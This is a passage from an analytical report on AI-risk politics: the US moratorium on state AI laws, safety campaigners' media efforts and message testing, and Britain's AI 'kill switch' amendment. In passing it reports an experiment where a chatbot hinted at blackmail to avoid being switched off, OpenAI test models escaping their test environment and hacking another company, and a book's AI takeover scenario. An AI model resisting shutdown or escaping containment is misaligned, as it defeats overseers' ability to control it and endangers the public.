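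Pollsters did ask how much people had heard about the bill as a whole. In early June, 26 percent of adults had heard nothing at all about it, 40 percent had heard a little and only 11 percent had heard a great deal, according to Ipsos' *Americans support extending some tax cuts in House budget*. A poll for a Democratic group, described in Priorities USA's *New polling highlights media challenges for Dems around GOP budget bill* (2025), put the share who had heard nothing at 48 percent. By the last days of June, 38 percent of registered voters told Morning Consult (2025) that they had seen, read or heard "a lot" about it. The three pollsters asked different questions, and Morning Consult surveyed only registered voters, so the figures do not show a trend. They do suggest an upper limit on awareness of the ban, because few people who had heard nothing about the bill can have known about a provision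 that filled about two of its thousand pages.

### One national rule, or none

Supporters of the moratorium wanted AI companies to face a single set of rules. State legislators had filed more than 1,000 AI-related bills by June 2025, and 28 states had adopted at least 75 measures that year, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures cited by Tuquero. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing on 8 May that a patchwork of rules would be "quite burdensome". At the same hearing, Cruz asked whether the executives would support a ten-year "learning period" without comprehensive state regulation. He later argued that 50 different regimes would drive AI development abroad and make the US lose the race with China. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, generally liked local control but thought it unworkable for AI. He told NOTUS that the states were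 acting because Congress had not.

Opponents answered that the clause would have suspended state laws without setting a national rule to replace them. Scott Wiener, the Californian state senator who had written SB 1047, said Congress was capable of "failing to act while also banning states from acting". The 260 state lawmakers, from both parties and all 50 states, warned that the moratorium would wipe out laws protecting patients, consumers and artists. Pete Furlong of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of the technology industry, argued that safer products would earn trust and spread further, and that a ten-year ban would stop states from dealing with harms nobody had yet foreseen.

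The complaint about a patchwork is reasonable, especially from a small company that sells one product in every state. But it is an argument for a federal law, and Congress's record gave little reason to expect one during the ban's ten years. The argument about China is less convincing, because most of the state laws in Tuquero's analysis concerned subjects such as health care, elections, employment and the government's own use of AI. Repealing a rule about political advertisements would do little to help anyone train a better model.

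Extinction barely came into the public argument. Tuquero's examples of AI's harms were apps that make fake nude pictures, trouble in schools, and a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. The AP article came closest when it mentioned Wiener's vetoed bill on advanced models. AI safety groups took part alongside groups with other concerns. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025) describes a petition that it organised with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for safeguards on advanced AI. Leicht feared that this sort of alliance would push extinction off the agenda, while Transformer thought it was necessary to get people to listen. The alliance helped to defeat a clause that would have blocked laws on catastrophic risk, but hardly anybody outside it would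 have learned about that risk from the campaign.

Polls found that most voters, once told about the moratorium, agreed with its opponents. In Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), 59 percent of 1,022 voters opposed putting the moratorium in the budget bill, and 73 percent wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. Common Sense Media was campaigning against the moratorium, and some of its questions were leading, such as one in which 81 percent agreed that Congress "shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade".

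The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) used plainer wording. In its poll of 763 people who had voted in 2024, 55 percent opposed legislation to "block states from regulating AI for ten years", 18 percent supported it and 27 percent were unsure. The question did not mention a national standard or China, so the moratorium's supporters could object that it left out their case. Some respondents may also have made up an opinion on the spot.

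### The idea comes back

Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, had said in June that supporters could always bring the moratorium back as a separate bill. Their next attempt was another rider. In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, showed interest in adding a similar provision to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes every year. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported the plan for StateScoop on 19 November. ("Preempt" is the lawyers' word for a federal law overriding a state one.)

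Nobody had published a text at that point, but opponents were ready. Almost at once, the Institute for Family Studies released another poll, which found 57 percent against the provision and 19 percent in favour. The write-up opened with the 99–1 defeat. Congress passed the defence bill without the provision.

The White House had meanwhile prepared an executive order, and a draft leaked in November. Trump signed it on 11 December with Cruz beside him. The order required the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" laws, a threat the Senate had also used in June. A president cannot repeal state laws, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) pointed out that week, so the order relied on courts to strike them down and on states' need for money.

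Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an AP article from June, reported that state legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, and that Republicans had written some of them. It also said the White House had given no sign that it had sued a state under the order or withheld any money. That is hard to reconcile with Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), which mentions a Justice Department suit over Colorado's AI law. Perhaps the suit did not count as enforcement of the order, but neither article explains this. Colorado replaced the law with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled.

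### A bargain instead of a ban

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but leave states free to regulate how people use them. In exchange, the largest developers would have to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A company that broke the safety rules could owe up to $1 million a day.

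Even the people most worried about those risks disagreed about the bargain. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed overriding the states. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, said the bargain would turn the current minimum of protection into a maximum.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for the most advanced AI, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. In support of federal regulation, Bullock gave the example of Illinois, which requires audits but lets AI companies choose and pay their auditors, who will be tempted to compete by being lenient. A federal agency with the power to license auditors and write detailed rules could prevent that. Bullock objected to the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", which no existing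 law of this kind uses, so nobody could be sure how many state laws the courts would strike down. Bullock expected that most of the AI safety community would have accepted the draft or stayed neutral if it had replaced only the state laws on catastrophic risk with a stronger federal version.

This time the press covered the clause on state laws from the start. Roll Call put it in the headline on the day the draft came out, as did Kelley (2026) in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Opponents had started even earlier. Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, had polled voters in both sponsors' districts in May, and ARI was already running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan not to support a ban. Within a week of the draft's release, a leading House Democrat had undercut it, as reported in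 Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill taken from the draft. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Washington Examiner* covered the bill the same day in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), a headline about oversight of AI companies rather than limits on the states.

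| Proposal | First coverage | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May 2025 | Technology press the next morning; AP five days after the text appeared | Senate removed the clause |
| Defence bill, November 2025 | Before any text existed | Congress left it out |
| Executive order, December 2025 | From a leaked draft, weeks before the signing | In force, but cannot repeal state laws |
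| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Same day, with the states in the headline | Sponsors introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Same day, as an oversight bill | Awaiting a vote, with changes planned |

Reporters covered the later attempts sooner, but the comparison is not entirely fair. Obernolte and Trahan announced their draft and asked for comments, and the president signed his order in front of cameras. The defence bill is the best comparison, because the provision would again have been a rider in a very long bill on another subject. Reporters knew about the provision before it was written, partly because they and the campaigners had learned from the June fight what to look for. However, much of this early reporting was in specialist publications such as StateScoop and Nextgov, and the specialist press had also been quick in May 2025.

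By the end of November 2026 Congress had still not passed a law overriding the states. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override state laws such as Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power. The FRONTIER Act is the leading bill in the House, which the Democrats will control from January 2027, and Trahan wants to change the bill's central bargain. A summary that Trahan released on 19 November proposes "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one does. Broadband Breakfast points out that somebody would have to decide which laws meet that test.

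## 2025–2026: campaigners pay for mass audiences and test their messages

Few voters learned anything about extinction from the campaign against the moratorium. From late 2025, AI safety groups tried harder to reach the public directly, after a decade in which their donors had mostly paid for efforts to persuade elite institutions. The groups promoted a book for general readers, collected celebrities' signatures, appeared in a documentary and paid online video makers to cover the subject. Marketing specialists who shared their fears tested which messages might move people to act, and advised the groups not to start with extinction.

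Jeffrey Ladish, a security engineer who left Anthropic in 2022, founded Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how AI systems can evade human control. After a couple of years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he too decided that there was now plenty of such research and too few people to explain it. He told a gathering of video makers in Berkeley that the field's technical terms "don't mean anything" to outsiders. He got through to strangers in bars and airports more easily by telling them that everyone might die.

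### A book, a petition and a film

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that developers cannot choose exactly which goals an AI system ends up with, because they train it on enormous amounts of data instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. A superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals would, they argue, take the resources that humans need to live, and nobody could stop it. One part of the book is a fictional story of such a takeover. They propose an international agreement to halt development.

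The book became a *New York Times* best-seller, though sales figures don't show how many buyers already agreed with it. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, and others blamed inflammatory talk by "doomers". A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book. That is weak evidence that the book caused the attack, but campaigners who tell millions of people that a few companies may kill everyone have to consider how the least stable listeners will react.

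On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". The 22-word statement of 2023 had made no demand, and the pause letter of the same year had set an end date, which the new statement did not. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) noted that Silicon Valley had not heeded the pause letter.

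More than 700 scientists, politicians and entertainers had signed by the launch, according to Daily Sabah's *Prince Harry, Meghan join hundreds urging AI superintelligence ban*. They ranged from Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former aide to President Trump. The mix of signatories was itself newsworthy, and the Associated Press headline, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025), named four of them. Only Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, had a background in computing. Fox, CBS and *The Guardian* also covered the launch, according to the Future of Life Institute.

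By that evening the statement had over 15,000 signatures. The Center for AI Safety later noted that the count had passed 50,000, and the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters eventually put it at about 134,000. Signers did not necessarily fear extinction, since the statement's preamble also mentions economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom, dignity and control, and puts extinction last. The count does not separate people who signed because of unemployment from those who signed because of Yudkowsky.

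In March 2026 the institute widened the appeal further with a declaration of "pro-human" principles, signed by labour unions and a conservative think tank. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) presented the declaration as the work of a coalition from across the political spectrum. Its themes included human control and the accountability of AI companies, which people can support without expecting a catastrophe.

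*The AI Doc* came out the same month. By April its trailer, which features Ladish prominently, had 5.8 million views on YouTube. A trailer can introduce the idea that AI might be dangerous, but it has little time to explain why. Its view count also doesn't show how many people went on to watch the film.

### What a million views are worth

ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views for all its videos in 2025 and the first months of 2026. One paid collaboration with another channel in 2025 received 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular science programme *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million.

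View counts are a poor measure of persuasion, however. They record plays, so one person who plays a video twice can count twice. They don't show whether viewers reached the part about AI, believed it, or remembered it a week later. They also don't show where viewers live, which matters to a British group that wants to influence British lawmakers. The comparison with ControlAI's own channel also leaves out what the sponsored videos cost.

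Most people who watched the *SciShow* episode presumably came for *SciShow*, and many would have watched whatever the topic. They are a more useful audience for campaigners than the few people who look up a campaign group, because fewer of them will have known the argument already. Judging what ControlAI's spending achieved would require counting how many viewers changed their views or contacted a politician, and comparing them with similar people who had not seen the video.

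Other funders took the same approach. By April 2026, the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects through a digital media programme, and it planned to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form. The Berkeley gathering came at the end of an eight-week fellowship for experienced creators. Fellows had to devote 60 percent of their output during those weeks to AI's effects on society, which could mean workplace automation as well as catastrophe. Janet Oganah, a fellow whose TikTok audience is about 70 percent women, mostly covers AI as it relates to work.

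Paying a presenter also doesn't guarantee that they will agree with the sponsor. Hank Green, who made the paid post for ControlAI on his science channel, said he took the various views seriously but leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. His honesty probably makes him more credible to his viewers, but it is harder to say whether it makes them more worried about extinction.

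Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, described how much depends on a video's title. Few people at first watched his video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot hinted that it might blackmail someone to stop people from switching it off. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to receive 10 million views. Frightening words can get people to click, but viewers who decide that a title exaggerated a laboratory test may distrust the next warning.

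In autumn 2026, creators including the engineer Mark Rober and the animation channel Kurzgesagt led a campaign for a global slowdown of AI through international agreements. The Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the campaign's signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* puts the creators' combined following at more than 300 million subscribers. That total may count someone who subscribes to five of the channels five times, and many subscribers will not have seen anything about the campaign.

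### The case against starting with extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction mostly fail to move people. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans concerned about AI safety. They want a popular movement because they think politicians will otherwise follow the technology lobby, but they think three features of human psychology prevent the threat of extinction from inspiring one.

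According to terror management theory, people who are reminded of their own deaths defend their self-esteem and existing beliefs, so they minimise or reject the information. A title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may therefore catch people's attention and then lead them to dismiss it. This would explain why Spartz's "murder" video could attract millions without starting a movement. But the theory would also have explained a video that nobody watched, so it is hard to test against view counts. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for it comes from other settings, such as cancer care and advertising.

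They also argue that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an AI ability doubles every six months. Someone who sees it rise from 1 to 2 in the first half-year and expects the same increase each time will predict 11 after five years, but the true figure is 1,024. This makes a scenario like *AI 2027*, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement, feel unrealistic. The error plausibly explains why people doubt that superintelligence will arrive soon. It explains less well why campaigners and everyone else differ, because highly educated people make the same mistake even when they know about it.

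Finally, people remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to themselves, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Parents can easily imagine losing a child, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and the nearest familiar examples are films such as *The Terminator*, which make the idea seem like entertainment. The 1983 television film *The Day After* did affect public opinion about nuclear war, but Trippenbach and colleagues argue that its viewers had grown up with pictures of Hiroshima, and many of them remembered bombed cities.

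They cite Google searches as evidence that the warnings had failed. Searches for "AI extinction" rose from a very low base to a peak in late May 2023, when the 22-word statement came out, and the Bletchley summit hardly affected them. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had confided in a chatbot. But people who worry about extinction have no particular reason to search for "AI extinction". The Raine case also involved a named boy, a grieving family and a lawsuit, so searches may have risen as much because of the event itself as because the subject was close to home.

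### Ranking eighteen messages

Trippenbach and colleagues then surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, finishing the day before the superintelligence statement appeared. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions. In each question they saw four random messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. A message that people chose as "most" and "least" equally often would score about zero. With this method people have to choose between messages, whereas in an ordinary survey they can rate everything as important.

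| Theme | Average score | Further findings |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People in focus groups seldom connected a threat to their own job with political action |
| Children | High | The three messages did about equally well |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Moderate | Appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | Low | Did best among people aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Low | One unpopular message pulled down the average |
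| Existential risk | Lowest | Fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 |

The result suggests that extinction is not the strongest opening. This fits Seismic's earlier research, in which the public ranked existential risk below job losses and the effect on relationships as a concern about AI. But the ranking only compares themes with each other, so it does not show how many of the 18 messages, if any, would move people to act. The survey had no control group that saw no message. It asked respondents to predict their own behaviour, which people often do badly, and did not check whether anyone signed or wrote anything.

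The psychological explanations do not fit the ranking very well either. Weapons of mass destruction also kill people on an enormous scale, and the message testers connect the success of the messages about children with memories of teenagers' suicides. If mentions of death put people off, both themes should have done badly. Lack of personal relevance explains more, but inequality and mental health did worse than weapons of mass destruction, even though they are closer to most people's lives. Respondents may have thought extinction unlikely, or may not have seen what a letter to their representative would do about it.

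### Starting with jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigners begin with jobs, children and relationships, then press for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. For example, public anger about chatbots and suicide might lead to mandatory safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. They suggest that environmentalism developed similarly, when separate worries about air, wildlife and energy combined into one political cause.

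A survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States and Britain, identified groups that campaigners might reach first. It sorted respondents into 20 groups by their answers to 15 questions. One promising group, the "World Guardians", consists of older and richer people who vote, sign petitions and worry about society more than about their own jobs. Their inclusion seems to conflict with the claim that people need a personal stake, and suggests that a minority may respond to larger dangers.

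The plan depends heavily on the second step. Legislators who are angry about a teenager's death may settle for age limits on chatbots, as Trippenbach and colleagues admit. Even a strict safety test may check for the wrong thing, since testing how a chatbot responds to a suicidal user doesn't show whether the system would copy itself to another computer. However, a law that gives auditors access to AI companies could later be used to examine both. The alliance against the moratorium is a partial precedent, since groups with more immediate concerns helped preserve the states' power to regulate catastrophic risk, but that required no new rules.

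Tests by the Existential Risk Observatory support a more hopeful view of direct warnings. In 2023 it asked American and Dutch participants about the likely causes of human extinction, showed them an article or video about the risk from AI, and asked again. More participants named AI the second time, which suggests that at least some people can take in the message. But participants could easily guess what the researchers were interested in, and naming a risk in a questionnaire takes far less commitment than joining a campaign.

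The randomised experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are stronger evidence on this point because they had a control group. They found that a few headlines made readers slightly more inclined to think AI capable of catastrophe. These experiments measured belief, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues asked about action, so the two sets of findings are compatible. A frightening article may convince some readers that extinction is possible without giving them a reason to do anything about it.

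### Who pays for AI reporters

Some of the donors who financed research and advocacy also pay for journalism, mainly through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, founded in 2022. Its one-year fellowship combines three months of training with nine months in a newsroom; past hosts include CBS News and *TIME*. Fellows earn $75,000 to $135,000 (Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, *Fellowship*). The centre also gives reporters grants of $1,000 to $20,000. In October 2026 it pledged another $10 million for newsrooms and larger projects by the end of 2027 (Tani 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, Semafor). The first $480,000 went to *Machine Gods*, a video podcast at the American public broadcaster NPR (Abu-Fadel 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*).

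Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, counts nearly $26 million in donations to the centre since 2022. Coefficient Giving, the foundation funded by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave 89 percent of that, and Jaan Tallinn gave 8 percent. The centre also owns Transformer, the publication that criticised the safety movement for excluding the public. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving as its main funder and says funders play no part in editorial decisions.

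Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, describes two firewalls, one between donors and the centre, and another between the centre and newsrooms. Fellows work under their host's editors, and Tarbell does not assign stories or angles. It discloses donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support.

That last rule became an issue in autumn 2025. A Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to non-profits that criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute, which is also a Tarbell donor. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) revealed that OpenAI complained to NBC about who had paid the reporter, but did not object to the reporting itself, and that NBC quietly added a disclosure. According to Manifund, the institute had supplied less than 1 percent of Tarbell's money. Readers should still have been told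 of the connection when the story came out, because the donor was a party to the dispute.

The broader accusation is that donors are buying coverage of their own concerns. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed stories by the 2025 fellows and found safety and regulation among the most frequent topics. Its examples are mostly about self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, data security and data centres' energy use. Only one, about AI models that mislead users while pursuing their own ends, is close to the fear of extinction. The review also didn't compare the fellows with reporters without Tarbell's support, who wrote about the same harms, so it cannot show how the funding changed coverage. Tani found that fellows had produced scoops, including some that were positive about AI or critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

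A funder can still influence coverage by choosing what to pay for, so firewalls do not fully answer the accusation. *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026) lists six subjects for the smaller grants, including AI companies' accountability, effects on labour and developments in China, but not extinction. The new fund's priorities include the political influence of AI companies and their allies. The influence of Tarbell's own donors is also a legitimate subject, but a reporter may be less inclined to propose it to Tarbell. Crosson says the fund will support a wider range of perspectives, a claim that can be checked against its later grants.

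AI companies put money into journalism too. OpenAI has supported the American Journalism Project, which finances local news. It has also supported AI fellowships at the Lenfest Institute, and it has a content partnership with *The Washington Post*. A newsroom that refused money from everyone with an interest in AI would have to find another way to pay reporters, at a time when many newsrooms are laying off staff. NBC took on its Tarbell fellow about a month before it announced major cuts.

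Tani still thought that editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view, given how little the public trusts the media. Semafor itself had briefly taken a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work. A leading thinker on ethics in non-profit media declined to comment to Tani because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

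## 2026: the British "kill switch" amendment and similar safety clauses

While ControlAI was paying YouTube presenters to reach the public, it was also asking British lawmakers to change the law. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful AI models, but by the spring of 2026 the government had not brought any to Parliament. Backbench MPs can introduce private members' bills, but these very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. An amendment to a government bill at least gets parliamentary time, because ministers want the bill to pass.

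The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates Britain's rules on protecting the computer networks behind essential services and extends them to data centres. In May 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP from Leeds, proposed an amendment to the bill that newspapers called an AI "kill switch". ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the group worked with Sobel to propose the change, but does not say who wrote which parts.

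### What new clause 12 would have done

The clause, set out in *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), would have let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system running in one. Even if Parliament had passed the clause, the Secretary of State could not have used these powers until ministers made the regulations, which the clause did not require them to do.

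The Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- that there was a security or operational compromise of a relevant computer network;
- that an AI system had caused it or contributed to it, whether or not the system was acting autonomously;
- that the compromise posed a "catastrophic risk".

A risk counted as catastrophic if it was reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life. This threshold was far below extinction. For example, a gang that used a chatbot to black out a region could have triggered the power without killing anyone.

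The clause was also narrower than its supporters implied. It covered only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to operators of essential services. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked another company, which Sobel cited as a reason for the kill switch. If those models had been running in a British data centre, a lawyer could have argued that the clause did not apply, because hardly anyone had access to them yet. ControlAI's Andrea Miotti said the power would also help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. But a model that had not yet compromised any network would not have met the first condition.

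Data centres would have had to install equipment for carrying out a shutdown order and hold regular emergency exercises, and failing to do so would have been a crime. After giving an order, the Secretary of State would have had seven days to report it to Parliament. If ministers closed a data centre because its operator was breaking the rules, the operator could have asked the High Court to intervene or award compensation. Computer Weekly reported that operators would get as much notice as possible, but the amendment required notice only of "the action taken", which could mean telling operators afterwards.

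ControlAI also claimed that the amendment defined superintelligence, perhaps for the first time in any law, but the wording it quoted gives superintelligence as an example of a dangerous system without defining it. The wording comes from a separate duty to report every six months on possible causes of AI emergencies, including the development of systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", among them systems "described as 'superintelligent AI'". The shutdown power did not depend on this wording.

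Parliamentary rules probably explain this arrangement. An amendment has to fall within the subject of the bill, here the security of computer networks. A ban on superintelligence was unlikely to qualify, but a report on threats to those networks could. In September Sobel introduced a private member's bill, drafted by ControlAI, that did contain a ban. It would make it a crime to develop AI that could seriously damage national security by subverting or displacing the human authorities in charge. Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill with a similar aim in the United States.

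Eleven MPs added their names to new clause 12. Seven were Labour, including John McDonnell and Dawn Butler, and two were Conservatives, including the former science minister George Freeman. The others were Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru and the independent Iqbal Mohamed. The eleven represent a wide range of political opinion but a small fraction of the 650 members of the House of Commons.

### How an amendment gets a hearing

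An MP tables an amendment by giving the text to parliamentary clerks, who publish it with the names of its supporters. A small committee first examines the bill line by line. The chair of this Bill's committee explained in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026) that the committee makes decisions in the order of the published list, leaving new clauses until the end. At the next stage, called report, any MP can take part. The Speaker selects which amendments to discuss, without giving reasons, and groups them for debate.

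Selection does not guarantee a vote. Because the government has a majority, most amendments it opposes are certain to lose, and MPs usually withdraw these or never formally move them. The MPs who propose them often want a minister's answer on the record or a promise to look at the problem. In the House of Lords, members label some proposals "probing amendments". UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) contains one from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, which would have stopped ministers from using regulations to weaken Parliament's scrutiny of a code of practice.

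The Commons debated new clause 12 on 16 June 2026, together with 18 other new clauses and 28 amendments. MPs moved between food supplies, fair trials abroad and Chinese components in cars, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Sobel said he had sat in the chamber for two hours before speaking. The defence secretary had also recently resigned, which gave political reporters a bigger story.

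MPs voted on three of the proposals, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). They rejected a strategy on dependence on foreign technology by 255 to 77, a register of hostile states by 258 to 151, and limits on sharing information with countries without fair trials by 246 to 162. They did not vote on new clause 12, so there is no list of who supported or opposed it, as with the American moratorium in the House.

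### The Lords and the government's answer

Advocates have a better chance of getting an amendment debated in the Lords, where nobody selects amendments and a peer can normally get a debate on any that is relevant to the bill. The government also has no majority there and can lose votes, though the Commons can reverse those defeats. But peers examined this Bill in Grand Committee, which holds no votes. If anyone opposes an amendment there, its proposer has to withdraw it but can propose it again at report stage.

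In a July PoliticsHome article, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel asked the Lords to take up his proposal. Clement-Jones proposed his own version. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, which relied on a BBC report, quotes him calling it a "vital safety net" for use only as a last resort. He wanted a way to stop a runaway system "before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure". His version therefore seems to allow earlier intervention than Sobel's clause, which required a compromise to have already happened.

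Ministers at first seemed interested in a similar measure. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. A week later the Cabinet Office rejected the kill switch, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*). It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which cited the BBC.

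This is a good objection to relying on a kill switch alone, but a weaker one to having a kill switch at all. Sobel had conceded in July that the power had limits. If a system in a London data centre were attacking British hospitals, shutting it down might help even if copies existed in Virginia. A stronger argument would have been that the same data centre might also run the hospitals' own software, so shutting it down could cause some of the disruption it was meant to prevent.

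On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced other measures in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The government was planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm and considering how the Bill could deal with loss of control, for example by having near misses reported. A week later it tabled its own amendment on AI incidents. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, detailed regulations and a consultation with industry would follow. None of these announcements included a power to shut anything down.

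The idea of reporting near misses drew much less attention. In February the Conservative technology spokesman Ben Spencer had proposed that companies report new kinds of failure involving machine learning, even when someone had prevented the damage (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). Another amendment, debated alongside the kill switch in June, would have sent technical details of AI incidents to the AI Security Institute within 72 hours. By October the government was pursuing much the same aim. The earlier amendments and the summer's incidents may each have contributed, but Narayan did not credit either.

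The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take up the Bill again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The Bill was therefore close to becoming law in early December.

### The same idea in May and in September

Two politicians proposed much the same kill switch a few months apart, which allows a rough comparison of coverage before and after the summer's incidents.

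| Date in 2026 | Outlet | Readership | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Computer Weekly | IT trade | Sobel's amendment |
| Before the June debate | *The Telegraph* | General | Sobel's amendment |
| Early September | BBC | General | Clement-Jones's amendment and Sobel's planned bill |
| 6–7 September | SecurityLab, IT Pro | IT trade | The proposed kill switch |
| 11 September | BBC | General | The government's rejection |
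| 12 September | Press Association, on Nation.Cymru | General | The government's rejection |
| 14 September | TechRadar | Technology | The government's rejection |

In September, more general-audience outlets covered the story, and it spread further. Antipov (2026) covered the proposal for the Russian site SecurityLab in *Британия хочет красную кнопку для ИИ* ("Britain wants a red button for AI"). The phrase "kill switch" cannot explain the difference in coverage between May and September, since Computer Weekly had already used it in its May headline.

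But the table lists articles that are easy to find, and a full archive search might turn up more from May. The number of outlets also overstates how many editors judged the story important. TechRadar and Slashdot repeated BBC reports, and Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, also cited the BBC, so one decision at the BBC may explain much of the difference.

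By September, Andy Burnham had also become prime minister and given AI policy a place in the Cabinet. Clement-Jones had joined the campaign, and Sobel was about to introduce a more dramatic bill. The government, which had not endorsed the idea in May, had since rejected it. The Press Association and Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, covered the rejection as news in itself.

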